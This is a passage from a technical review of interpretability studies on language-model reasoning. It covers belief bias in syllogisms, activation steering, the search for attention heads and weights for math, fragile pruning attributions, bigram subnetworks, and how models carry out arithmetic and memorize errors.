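The content effect here is the average of two gaps: how much better a model does on valid arguments when the conclusion is plausible, and how much better it does on invalid ones when the conclusion is implausible. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. Belief bias may therefore be a minor problem for current models that reason at length before answering, at least on arguments as short as these.

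### Where world knowledge enters

Kim and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 345 million parameters, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right answer is C, and the tempting wrong answer is B, which repeats the first premise. They ran the model on normal and altered syllogisms and copied activations from one run into the other to find the attention heads that affected the answer.

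Some early heads favor B because "all A are" was followed by B earlier in the text. Other heads detect that B occurs twice. A head in layer 11 uses this information to lower the score of B, and later heads carry C to the end of the sentence, where the model gives its answer. The model thus corrects an initial tendency to repeat itself rather than applying a rule of logic. The ability is also far from general, since GPT-2 Medium was right 67% of the time on this form of syllogism but only 4% on another valid form.

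The researchers then replaced the outputs of these heads with their averages, and separately did the same to all the other heads. The identified heads were both necessary and sufficient for the model's original performance when the terms were letters and when the premises were believable, such as "All men are humans." When the premises were false, as with the blond people, the heads were still necessary but no longer sufficient.

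World knowledge also affected the answer through the subject of the sentence, which should not affect whether C or B is right. Replacing the subject had no effect on average when the terms were letters, but when they were words, it lowered C's lead over B by an average of 0.66 on the model's internal score, with large variation between examples.

Kim and colleagues conclude that additional attention heads carry world knowledge and contaminate the reasoning. They infer this from the two tests without showing which heads are responsible, and the result of the subject test could also come from feed-forward layers. The first test suggests that the other heads also do some good. If they mainly biased the model toward believable answers, averaging them out should have raised its score on the false premises, but the score stayed below the full model's. A mask that kept only the identified heads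 would therefore be a poor way to remove the bias.

Bertolazzi and colleagues computed two internal directions, a validity direction for judging an argument valid or invalid and a plausibility direction for judging a statement true or false. In their two main models, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.53 to 0.64, whereas the validity direction had little similarity to directions from two unrelated tasks. Adding the plausibility direction changed the models' judgments of validity, and adding the validity direction changed their judgments of plausibility. Models whose two directions were more alike tended to have stronger content effects, meaning that plausibility influenced their validity judgments more.

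This fits the idea that models confuse validity with truth, but two features of the method could produce some of the similarity. The researchers grouped the examples by the models' own answers, so if a model tends to label believable arguments valid, its validity direction will partly encode plausibility. "Valid" and "true" are also both affirmative answers, so the two directions may share a general tendency to agree. The unrelated tasks, which asked whether a prompt was harmful and which of two terms was broader, don't clearly have an affirmative answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues then built steering vectors meant to separate the two concepts, and report that these reduced content effects and improved accuracy.

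### Steering with a fixed direction

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tried to reduce the bias in eight models with up to 9 billion parameters. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms and used 2,400 of them to compute a direction for each model, subtracting its average activation on arguments it misjudged from its average on those it judged correctly. They added the direction about three-quarters of the way through the model, where simple classifiers could best detect validity and plausibility. These results are for prompts with no examples, and the content effect is measured on the paper's own scale from 0 to 100.

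| Model | Accuracy | Content effect | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% (no gain) | 17.5 (no gain) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.3% → 74.1% | 32.4 → 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75.7% → 77.8% | 14.4 → 12.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3% (no gain) | 7.1 (no gain) | 0 |
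| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 | −1.5 |

With the fixed direction, no value of α improved on the original Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B by the researchers' chosen measure. On Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the best α was negative, which moves activations away from those associated with correct answers. This is hard to explain if the direction represents good reasoning. Valentino and colleagues found that negative values generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive values improved it on invalid ones. The direction seems to work mostly by making the model more or less likely to answer "valid".

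A simple example shows what such a shift can and can't do. Let v be +1 for valid arguments and −1 for invalid ones, let p be +1 for plausible conclusions and −1 for implausible ones, and suppose the model answers "valid" when its score is positive. If the score is 2v + p + 2, the model wrongly accepts invalid arguments with plausible conclusions. Subtracting 2 from every score corrects all the answers, although plausibility affects the score as much as before. If the score is v + 2p, the model wrongly rejects valid arguments with implausible conclusions, which score −1, and wrongly accepts invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, which score +1. Adding a constant to every score can't fix both errors, but removing the 2p term would.

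The researchers' measure of the content effect doesn't separate the influence of plausibility well from a general preference for one answer. Half of it compares accuracy on plausible and implausible arguments, but the other half compares accuracy on valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. A model that called every argument valid would score 50, even though plausibility had no influence on its answers. The same model would score 0 on the measure that Bertolazzi and colleagues use. The large drop in Llama 3.2 1B's score may therefore come partly from correcting such a preference.

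Valentino and colleagues chose α by dividing accuracy by the content effect, a ratio that can favor a worse model. With four worked examples in the prompt, it selected a setting that lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 40.6% to 30.7%, because the content effect fell by a slightly larger proportion. They also report results for the best of many α values on the test arguments and mention no separate set for choosing it, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

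### Choosing the direction's sign for each argument

One sign helps with valid arguments and the other with invalid ones, so Valentino and colleagues choose the sign for each argument. Their first version, adapted from conditional activation steering (CAST), compares the argument's activation with the average activations of valid and invalid training examples and steers toward the closer group's answer. Their own version, K-CAST, finds the training examples with the most similar activations and steers toward the majority's answer.

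On Llama 3.2 3B, CAST raised accuracy from 77.8% to 81.0%, and K-CAST raised it to 92.6% and cut the content effect from 17.5 to 4.0. On Qwen 2.5 3B, neither method changed accuracy by more than 0.6 points, but the content effect fell from 7.1 to 4.4 with CAST and to 5.2 with K-CAST.

The result for Llama is impressive, but the vote that sets the sign already predicts the answer. K-CAST uses 2,400 labeled examples to classify the argument as valid or invalid, then steers the model toward that answer. This resembles refitting the last layer of an image classifier. The result is good evidence that Llama's activations contained information about validity that the model was not fully using, but weaker evidence that steering improved the model's reasoning. Measuring the accuracy of the vote alone would show whether steering adds anything to it.

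Some later work changes the model's task so that validity and plausibility don't have to be separable inside the model. In SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition on separating content from formal reasoning, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 4B was still poor at syllogisms and strongly affected by their content. Its system has the language model translate each argument into logical formulas, which a theorem prover can check. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) finds that there is still no simple and effective way to separate content from form, particularly across languages. Its system reduces each argument to its abstract structure, which removes the believable or unbelievable words and leaves plausibility little influence on the answer.

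### Steering compared with masking

Steering is easier to adjust than a mask. It adds a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers while the model runs, and the vector's strength or sign can change with each input, as in K-CAST. A mask over weights can also be undone, but the masks in the earlier experiments stayed the same for every input within a task.

A direction can also capture a feature that is spread over many neurons, which a mask over single neurons can't isolate. But a difference of averages includes everything that distinguishes the two groups, as the comparison of math with trivia illustrates. It also doesn't show which components produced the feature. Kim and colleagues ablated heads to get a specific account of how GPT-2 arrives at C, whereas steering the residual stream affects whatever the later layers compute from it. Steering only selected attention heads is a compromise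 between the two.

Steering for syllogisms had moderate side effects. It raised perplexity on English text by 2.0% for Llama 3.2 1B, 4.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 8.6% for Gemma 2 9B, and on Chinese text by 12.3% for Gemma. The curvature edit, which had a broader aim, raised OLMo's perplexity by about 20%.

Valentino and colleagues also tried the steering vectors on two other reasoning tests. On ProntoQA, which requires deduction from several premises, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% in Llama and from 53.6% to 56.4% in Qwen, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% in Gemma. Rulebreakers tests whether a model detects when a formally valid step leads to a conclusion that a knowledgeable person would reject. Accuracy on this test fell from 92.0% to 85.6% in Gemma and from 40.2% to 38.6% in Llama, and did not change in Qwen. The test requires world knowledge, so a method that completely suppressed plausibility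 should lower accuracy.

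## Trying to isolate the parts that do the reasoning

Most of the methods described so far look for the shortcut and try to remove it. Some researchers instead look for the parts of a model that do the reasoning, hoping to protect them when compressing the model or strengthen them to improve its answers. To check that they have found the right parts, they usually delete them and see whether the reasoning fails. If it does, the model needs those parts to reason, but it may also use them for other tasks, so researchers need to test what else fails.

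### MathNeuro

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, look for weights that a language model needs for math but not for other language tasks. Their method, MathNeuro, requires only ordinary runs of the model, with no gradients or training. If the weight Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i, its score is

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖,

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j's activations across the tokens of a text. Even a small weight scores highly if its input is very active. The score comes from Wanda, a pruning method that deletes the lowest-scoring weights.

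MathNeuro adds up these scores over a set of math problems, and separately over other text, such as questions from MMLU or the reading test RACE. In each layer, it finds the top K% of weights for math and the top K% for the other text, then keeps the weights that are only in the math group.

Because of this subtraction, MathNeuro leaves out weights that matter a great deal for math if they also matter for other text. A weight has the same size in both scores, so only the activity of its input can differ. Suppose the cutoff is 10 on both lists, and an input has size 6 on math and 4 on other text. A weight of 2 on that input scores 12 and 8, so MathNeuro classifies it as math-specific. A weight of 4 on the same input scores 24 and 16, so MathNeuro discards it, although the ratio between its scores is the same and it contributes more.

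Christ and colleagues set the selected weights to zero in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models could then solve almost no GSM8K problems, while their scores on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as when the researchers deleted the same number of random weights. When the researchers skipped the subtraction and deleted all the top weights for math, the other abilities collapsed too. In Llama 3.2 1B, the selected weights made up only 1.51% of the model when MMLU was the other text and 1.84% when RACE was, and they were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

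Two searches with different samples of at least 100 texts shared about 95% of their selected weights. But the score depends only on fixed weights and average activations, so it should be stable whether or not each selected weight affects the answers.

The deletion might also have damaged the ability to write a long solution, which GSM8K requires and the multiple-choice questions of RACE and MMLU don't. In one example, the pruned Llama model's answer to a GSM8K problem was incoherent. This explanation is less likely because the same deletion destroyed performance on MathQA, which is multiple-choice, but mostly preserved performance on predicting ordinary text and on several tests of common sense. The deleted weights seem to matter especially for math, though deleting weights that only handle numbers could produce the same pattern. Because the common-sense tests also require some inference,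 the results give little reason to think that the method isolates reasoning in general.

Christ and colleagues also strengthened the selected weights, multiplying them by 1.1 in the smaller models and by 1.01 in the largest. Performance rose by 4% to 17% on GSM8K and by 5% to 35% on MATH, a set of harder problems, with no meaningful loss on RACE or MMLU. This is weaker evidence than the deletions, because scaling random weights also helped some models, and the researchers tried eight values of K and reported the best. Their GSM8K test also had only 200 questions, so each question was worth half a percentage point.

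### Heads for different kinds of thinking

*Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for attention heads that specialize in different steps of a problem. The researchers had GPT-4o break questions into steps and label each step with one of eight functions, such as retrieving information from the text, recalling a fact or calculating. Human annotators checked the results, leaving 570 questions with 3,402 steps. The researchers trained a classifier to predict a step's function from the outputs of a model's heads, and ranked the heads by their influence on its predictions. They then masked the top heads for each function by multiplying their outputs by 0.001.

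For six of the functions, the table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that stayed close to the originals. The control masked the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Function | Random heads masked | The function's own heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 85% | 8% |
| Recall | 84% | 38% |
| Calculation | 83% | 66% |
| Inference | 70% | 53% |
| Logic | 55% | 5% |
| Decision-making | 91% | 5% |

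These figures measure changes from the model's earlier answers, not errors. Some of the tests are also small. The decision-making percentages are consistent with a test of only 22 questions.

The evidence for calculation is weak. Masking the calculation heads had only a moderate effect on Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-3.2-3B, it left 80% of answers unchanged, compared with 70% when random heads were masked. In Yi-1.5-6B, the two percentages were identical.

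To test whether retrieval and recall use separate heads, Ma and colleagues masked the heads for each function in turn and tested both. In Qwen3-8B, masking each set clearly did more damage to its own function. Masking the retrieval heads left 38% of retrieval answers and 58% of recall answers unchanged, while masking the recall heads left 71% of retrieval answers and 30% of recall answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, masking the retrieval heads left only 33% of recall answers unchanged, slightly fewer than masking the recall heads did. By a graded measure of similarity, masking the recall heads did more damage to recall, but both sets clearly affect it.

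Masking the retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B throughout a problem also reduced accuracy on the later calculation, inference, logic and decision steps to zero. The retrieval heads may still do no arithmetic, since a model can't add numbers it hasn't found.

On 100 GSM8K problems, masking the calculation heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 82% to 38% and Qwen3-8B's from 94% to 34%. Ma and colleagues give no figures for masking random heads on these problems. They also tried to strengthen the calculation heads by steering their outputs toward those that accompany correct answers. Across four models, this added at most two correct answers out of 100.

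### Five heads that math depends on

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, use a faster search that measures accuracy directly. Removing each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads in turn would take 1,024 tests. Instead, they set a random 1% to 5% of the heads to zero, measure accuracy on 100 problems, and repeat this with other random sets, usually 100 or 200 times. They then fit the model

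accuracy ≈ baseline + sum of xⱼ over the removed heads,

where xⱼ is the effect of removing head j. A penalty pushes most of these effects to zero, and the five most negative ones identify the heads to test. The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up.

The table shows how math performance changed when Bair and colleagues removed five heads. The last column is the average change on four general tests.

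| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9% | 10.1% | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7% | 24.8% | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% | 37.8% | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5% | 31.9% | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6% | 22.1% | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8% | 22.5% | −0.2 |

Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8, while removing the selected heads lowered it by 40.6. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with their averages instead of zero still lowered the score by 36.3 points. The effect is therefore large and depends on which heads are removed. Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localize abilities more strongly, but the table gives little support for this in math, where the smallest Llama model lost a larger share of its score than the bigger ones did.

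In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads account for most of the damage. Earlier research on arithmetic had found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in an expression and the other to the second. Removing the five heads also lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic from 85.3% to 25.1%. As with the curvature edit, much of the lost "math reasoning" may be lost arithmetic ability. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, removing the five heads hardly affected accuracy on plain arithmetic (51.7% before and 49.7% after), so they must contribute something else that GSM8K problems require.

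The general tests are all multiple choice. Bair and colleagues don't report how removing the math heads affects programming or rhyming, for which they found separate heads. A head that helps with any long written answer could therefore be mistaken for a math head.

Bair and colleagues' own results include a similar case. Removing a single head from Llama 3.2 1B cut its MMLU score from 45.9% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, and also ruined its performance on a test of hazardous knowledge. Its scores on GSM8K and most of the other tests barely changed. They suggest that the head serves the format of multiple-choice knowledge questions, though the first two results alone could make it look like a knowledge head.

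The researchers also found heads they call universal, which they excluded from the sets of five. Removing one of these from Llama 3.1 8B lowered math scores by 81 points and general scores by 38, and often made the model repeat itself. Math evidently depends on universal heads too, although they aren't specific to it. Performance was poor when the researchers kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, so they conclude that the specific heads are "necessary, but not sufficient".

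### COMPASS: heads that start a worked solution

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) steer heads instead of removing them. They prompt a model to answer math problems directly and record each head's output at the end of the prompt. For each head, they compute the direction from its average output on problems the model gets wrong to its average output on problems it gets right.

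Such a direction exists in every head, so the method also estimates which heads can influence the answer. Let p₊ be the distribution of first tokens in the model's correct answers and p₋ the distribution in its wrong ones. The matrix W turns the residual stream into scores for the next token. The score of a head is

s = u · δ, with u = Wᵀ(p₊ − p₋),

where δ is what steering that head would add to the stream. A high score means that steering the head should favor first tokens that tend to precede correct answers. COMPASS steers the eight highest-scoring heads within a few late layers.

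| GSM8K accuracy | Direct answer | Direct answer with COMPASS | Prompt asking for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2% | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Gemma4-12B | 49.4% | 88.0% | 96.1% |

In a separate test, steering one head raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%. Reversing the direction in all eight heads lowered it to 46.8%. The settings chosen on GSM8K also raised Llama's accuracy from 60.4% to 71.1% on GSM-Plus, which contains deliberately altered versions of the same problems.

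The random controls were run on MATH-500, where Llama gained far less. Accuracy was 40.8% without steering, 45.0% with the selected heads, 41.1% with eight random heads from the same layers, and 39.7% with random directions in the selected heads. The choice of heads and the choice of directions both seem to matter, although the gain is small. In the main results for the same test, accuracy rises by only 2.8 points, from 42.4% to 45.2%.

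The first tokens make it fairly clear what these heads do. Correct answers often began with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. Steering makes the model write a short solution instead of stating an answer immediately. The paper's subtitle describes the work as finding "where reasoning lives", but the heads may only trigger the writing of steps, with the computation happening elsewhere. A useful comparison would be to start each answer with "To" without steering the heads.

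COMPASS also shows that detecting a property in a head doesn't guarantee that steering the head will help. Dutta and colleagues tested an older method that steers the heads in which a classifier can best tell correct from incorrect answers. On MATH-500, this method lowered Llama's accuracy from 40.8% to 23.6%.

### Problems with measuring importance

In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) asks whether one can measure a component's importance for reasoning reliably enough to decide what to prune. The study uses two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on its written reasoning, and two ordinary Qwen2.5 models. Each pair has one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

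A head's importance is the rise in the model's loss when the head's average output replaces its actual output. The result depends on which tokens the loss covers. When it covers only the final answer, the ranking of heads is close to arbitrary. A model that reasons in writing has usually stated the answer already, so replacing a head's output changes the loss little. In all four models, the average loss on the answer tokens corresponded to a probability above 99.6%. In the two distilled models, a single head received at least 96.9% of all the importance.

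Mishra ranked heads by their importance to either the reasoning tokens or the answer tokens, then pruned the lowest-ranked heads, removing 40 of 336 in the distilled 1.5B model and 44 of 336 in the other model. GSM8K accuracy was lower with the answer-token ranking than with the reasoning-token ranking, by 27.6 points in the distilled model (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 37.3) and 32.2 points in the other (26.4 to 38.6). Some of this gap may come from badly formed answers, since only 56% to 64% of answers were in a usable format with the answer-token ranking, compared with more than 97% with the reasoning-token ranking.

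Mishra blames the model's copying of an answer already in the text, but another result suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Without the reasoning in the text, the answer tokens were hard to predict, so the loss was no longer near zero, yet pruning by the resulting ranking still lowered scores by 27.6 and 35.9 points. The heads that help a model guess an answer immediately may differ from those that help it write out the reasoning. Bair and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring accuracy after the model has written its whole solution.

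Single neurons were even harder to rank. In the distilled 1.5B model, removing one neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024, less than the roughly 0.0001 that rounding alone can produce. Rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.059. The correlation rose to 0.367 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100, so the rankings became reproducible at about 100 neurons per group.

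Mishra also reports that the effects of single neurons cancel out. In 50 groups of 100 neurons, the individual effects always added up to a negative number, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases. This finding is less certain than the lack of reproducibility, because each individual effect is too small to measure reliably and a slight systematic error could give all 50 sums the same sign.

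Finally, Mishra tried to isolate neurons specific to reasoning by taking each neuron's importance for reasoning text and subtracting its importance for comparable text without reasoning. The table shows how much the loss on reasoning tokens rose after removing the top neurons in each ranking.

| Share of neurons removed | Top reasoning-specific neurons | Top neurons without subtraction |
|---|---|---|
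| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

Random groups raised the loss by only 0.007 to 0.085. The reasoning-specific neurons matter, but pruning that aims to preserve reasoning should protect the generally important neurons first.

Mishra tested only small models, and only on GSM8K. At 7 billion parameters, scoring the answer tokens lowered performance by 20.5 points in one model and raised it by 1.1 in the other, but with three repetitions both confidence intervals included zero, so the effect at that size is unresolved. The results on neurons and on separating reasoning from other work come from one family of models. The neuron scores also rely on a gradient approximation that failed Mishra's own check against true ablation.

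### Needed for reasoning, or used only for reasoning

The positive and negative findings conflict less than they seem to. Mishra's doubts about single neurons don't apply to whole attention heads, which are large enough to measure one at a time. MathNeuro selects weights individually but deletes millions of them together. Researchers may also be able to identify small sets of neurons as a group, like the roughly 200 that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement.

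The comparison of 0.98 with 1.31 doesn't refute specificity either, because it measures only damage to reasoning, and specificity depends on how that damage compares with the damage to other tasks. The parts whose removal harms reasoning most are often those that every task needs, such as the universal heads. Mishra doesn't report how removing either set of neurons affects ordinary text, so the 5% whose removal raised the loss by 0.98 might still be the more specific set. MathNeuro shows the same trade-off, since its subtraction spared other abilities by excluding weights that math also uses.

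The findings on heads are harder to reconcile. In Mishra's tests, a ranking of heads by reasoning-specific importance differed from the ordinary ranking no more than it differed between two halves of the data. One possible reason is that a ranking of hundreds of heads can miss the two or three that matter most in Bair and colleagues' results. Another is that Bair and colleagues compared math with multiple-choice questions, whereas one of Mishra's controls was the model's own reasoning in shuffled order, which contains the same words and numbers. Fewer heads will appear specific to reasoning when the comparison text is more similar to it.

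A few random heads can also be a poor control. In a preliminary test, Mishra removed one head from the distilled 7B model, and accuracy fell from 68.8% to 1.4%. Of three randomly chosen early heads, two had almost no effect when removed, but removing the third lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from this test and recommends using 10 to 20 random heads for each group of layers.

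A part that is specific to math problems can still carry a shortcut. The two-unit network from the beginning, with h₁ = s + c and h₂ = s − c, gets every conflict example wrong. On ordinary examples, where the shortcut s and the core feature c agree, h₂ is always 0, so deleting it changes nothing, while deleting h₁ leaves the network without an answer. A search on ordinary examples would therefore identify h₁ as the part that solves the problem. But h₁ is 0 on conflict examples, so strengthening it corrects none of the network's mistakes.

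## When statistical associations are part of the computation

Removing an association helps only if the network can work without it. If later parts of the network use the association as an input, removing it also damages what they compute. Studies of word pairs, arithmetic and memorized facts suggest that later parts often depend on associations in this way.

### A subnetwork that predicts from word pairs

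Word-pair associations such as "the" after "to" are also called bigram predictions. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the weights in GPT-2 and Pythia models that suffice for these predictions. Their mask keeps the association and deletes everything else, which is the opposite of what a shortcut mask does.

They learned the mask with continuous sparsification, the deterministic version of the basic recipe, and left out the normalization parameters and the embeddings, which turn tokens into activations and final activations into predictions. The search reduced

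cross-entropy(bigram probabilities, masked model's probabilities) + λ · (average mask value).

Cross-entropy is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match, and λ controls how strongly training favors removing weights. Each mask value starts at 0.5. The sigmoid that produces these values gets slightly steeper at every step, until almost all of them are close to 0 or 1.

In Pythia-1B, the resulting subnetwork had 1.38 million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings. Chang and Bergen compared its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next, with that of the bigram counts. The correlation was 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model and 0.987 for the best subnetwork of any size. About 82% of the selected weights were in feed-forward layers, and the first of these layers held more than any other.

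They then deleted only these weights from the full model. Its predictions became drastically worse, and it repeated one frequent token over and over when generating text. Given the prompt "This is a sentence that", GPT-2 large produced only line breaks. Deleting the same number of random weights, spread over the same parts of the network, had almost no effect.

If bigram predictions were separate from everything else, the damaged model should have become worse at predicting "the" after "to" but still used the rest of the passage. The first layer's role may explain why it didn't. Chang and Bergen measured how far activations would have to rotate to line up with the model's final activations, which it uses to predict the next token. In GPT-2 large, the first layer alone reduced the median rotation from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. Bigram subnetworks reproduce much of this shift. Later layers probably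 fail without activations that already point toward a plausible next token.

Changes during training also suggest that bigram weights are reused. At step 4,000 of Pythia-1B's training, a subnetwork of 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of about 0.949 with the bigram counts, but only 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that training had partly adapted the same weights to more refined predictions. They also trained a mask to imitate the full model with as few weights as possible. It kept 0.93% of the weights, but these included 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

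Finding a bigram subnetwork is weak evidence by itself, because a mask search can also find one among random weights. When the researchers kept Pythia-1B's trained embeddings and randomized everything else, an unrestricted search still reached a correlation of 0.986. The deletion test is stronger evidence, but its control matched only the number and location of the deleted weights. The mask may have selected unusually large weights, and removing those would do more damage whatever they compute. The search also did nothing to avoid weights that other predictions depend on, so a different set might produce the bigram predictions and do less harm when deleted.

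Chen and colleagues, by contrast, made Pythia less likely to predict "the" by truncating a late feed-forward layer, and the model could still complete the sentence about Madrid. It may be possible to remove the same association near the output, where it competes with other answers, but not near the input, where later layers build on it.

### Adding with many narrow rules

Arithmetic looks like a clear case of reasoning, since a sum has one right answer and a general method for finding it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", which is something between using such a method and recalling sums from training.

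Llama3-8B could still do most of its arithmetic when researchers left about 200 neurons, roughly 1.5%, free to vary in each of 16 middle and late feed-forward layers and held the other neurons in those layers at their averages. Most of these neurons respond to a narrow pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180. The researchers matched a neuron to a pattern if at least 60% of the problems that fit the pattern were among the problems the neuron affected most. By this test, 91% of the important neurons matched a pattern.

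Take 102 + 152. One neuron in layer 31 favors answers from 250 to 259. A neuron in layer 17 responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as both of these do. Their sum must therefore leave a remainder of 4, so it ends in 4 or 9. Other neurons detect even numbers, and two even numbers have an even sum. If each rule adds one point to every answer it allows, the scores are:

| Possible answer | In the 250s | Ends in 4 or 9 | Even | Total |
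|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 259 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 252 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 264 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The right answer scores highest even though no single rule identifies it. Without the rule about the 250s, 254 would tie with 264. The real model has many more rules, with different strengths. Its neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often pass information to later neurons instead of directly raising an answer's score.

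To test whether the model uses these rules, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule at a time to zero. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and most rules mattered less for problems that didn't fit them. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer. The researchers then removed neurons from several rules at once, choosing rules that fit each problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer this way brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage.

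A neuron that detects sums in the 250s does part of the addition, since it must respond to both numbers together. Its rule, "the answer is in the 250s", is correct but leaves several answers open, whereas word overlap can point to the wrong answer. Any of these neurons could still look like a shortcut to someone inspecting it alone, because such a rule is a crude way to add. The curvature edit may have caused arithmetic errors by deleting narrow rules of this kind.

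### Adding by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that the models' activations for a number a approximately follow

C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a fitted matrix. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circular dial with T marks, while the plain a gives the number's overall size. Together they trace a generalized helix.

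Adding then means turning the dials. For 37 + 45, the ten-mark dial starts at 7 and turns 5 more marks, past zero to 2, so the answer ends in 2. The hundred-mark dial reaches 82, and the overall size distinguishes 82 from 182. In principle, a network can do this with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that several dials are more accurate than one long scale, much as written digits are more accurate than a slide rule.

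To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with the helix approximation for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for principal component analysis, a standard statistical way to summarize them. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much harm as removing the activations entirely. In GPT-J, attention heads carry the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then mostly build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

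Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so the models' use of the trigonometric identity remains a hypothesis. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models, and they say that combining helices may be only one of several methods of addition.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to numbers with a remainder of 2 after division by 5 peaks once every five numbers, as a reading from a dial with five marks would. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism, alongside rules about ranges and digits. So a structured method could look like a collection of narrow rules when its neurons are examined one at a time. On either account, deleting the neurons that seem too crude to be reasoning would damage the model's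 ability to add.

### Wrong answers that depend on the right method

Memorized errors seem easier to remove, since they contribute nothing to correct answers. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of which had random wrong answers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct one, so the model could reproduce it only by memorizing it. Other models learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers in the training data.

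The addition model first learned to add. By step 4,000, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabeled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It memorized the wrong answers only later, and by the end it reproduced them almost perfectly while still solving new sums.

Even then, the model continued to compute the correct answers internally. The researchers applied its final prediction step to the activations of earlier layers. One layer before the end, this gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabeled sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. After the last layer, it gave the correct digit for about 0% and the memorized digit for about 100%. A larger network, Qwen2.5-0.5B trained from scratch on the same task, showed the same sequence.

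In the questions about people, memorization also depended on an intermediate step of the reasoning. To find the crush of Adam's mentor, a model must first identify the mentor, but it could memorize a wrong final answer without doing so. Du and colleagues removed from the activations the directions that identified the mentor. The probability of the memorized answers fell substantially, though less than the probability of correct answers to new questions. Their random control removed only one direction, while telling 20 possible mentors apart probably takes more, so some of the effect may come from removing more directions.

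In the addition model, the storage of an error was visible in single neurons. The model had memorized 3536 + 4028 as 6108, when the correct sum is 7564. The neuron that mattered most normally responded to sums from about 7,000 to 9,000 and to some smaller ones. After memorization, it kept this general pattern, but its activation for this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18.

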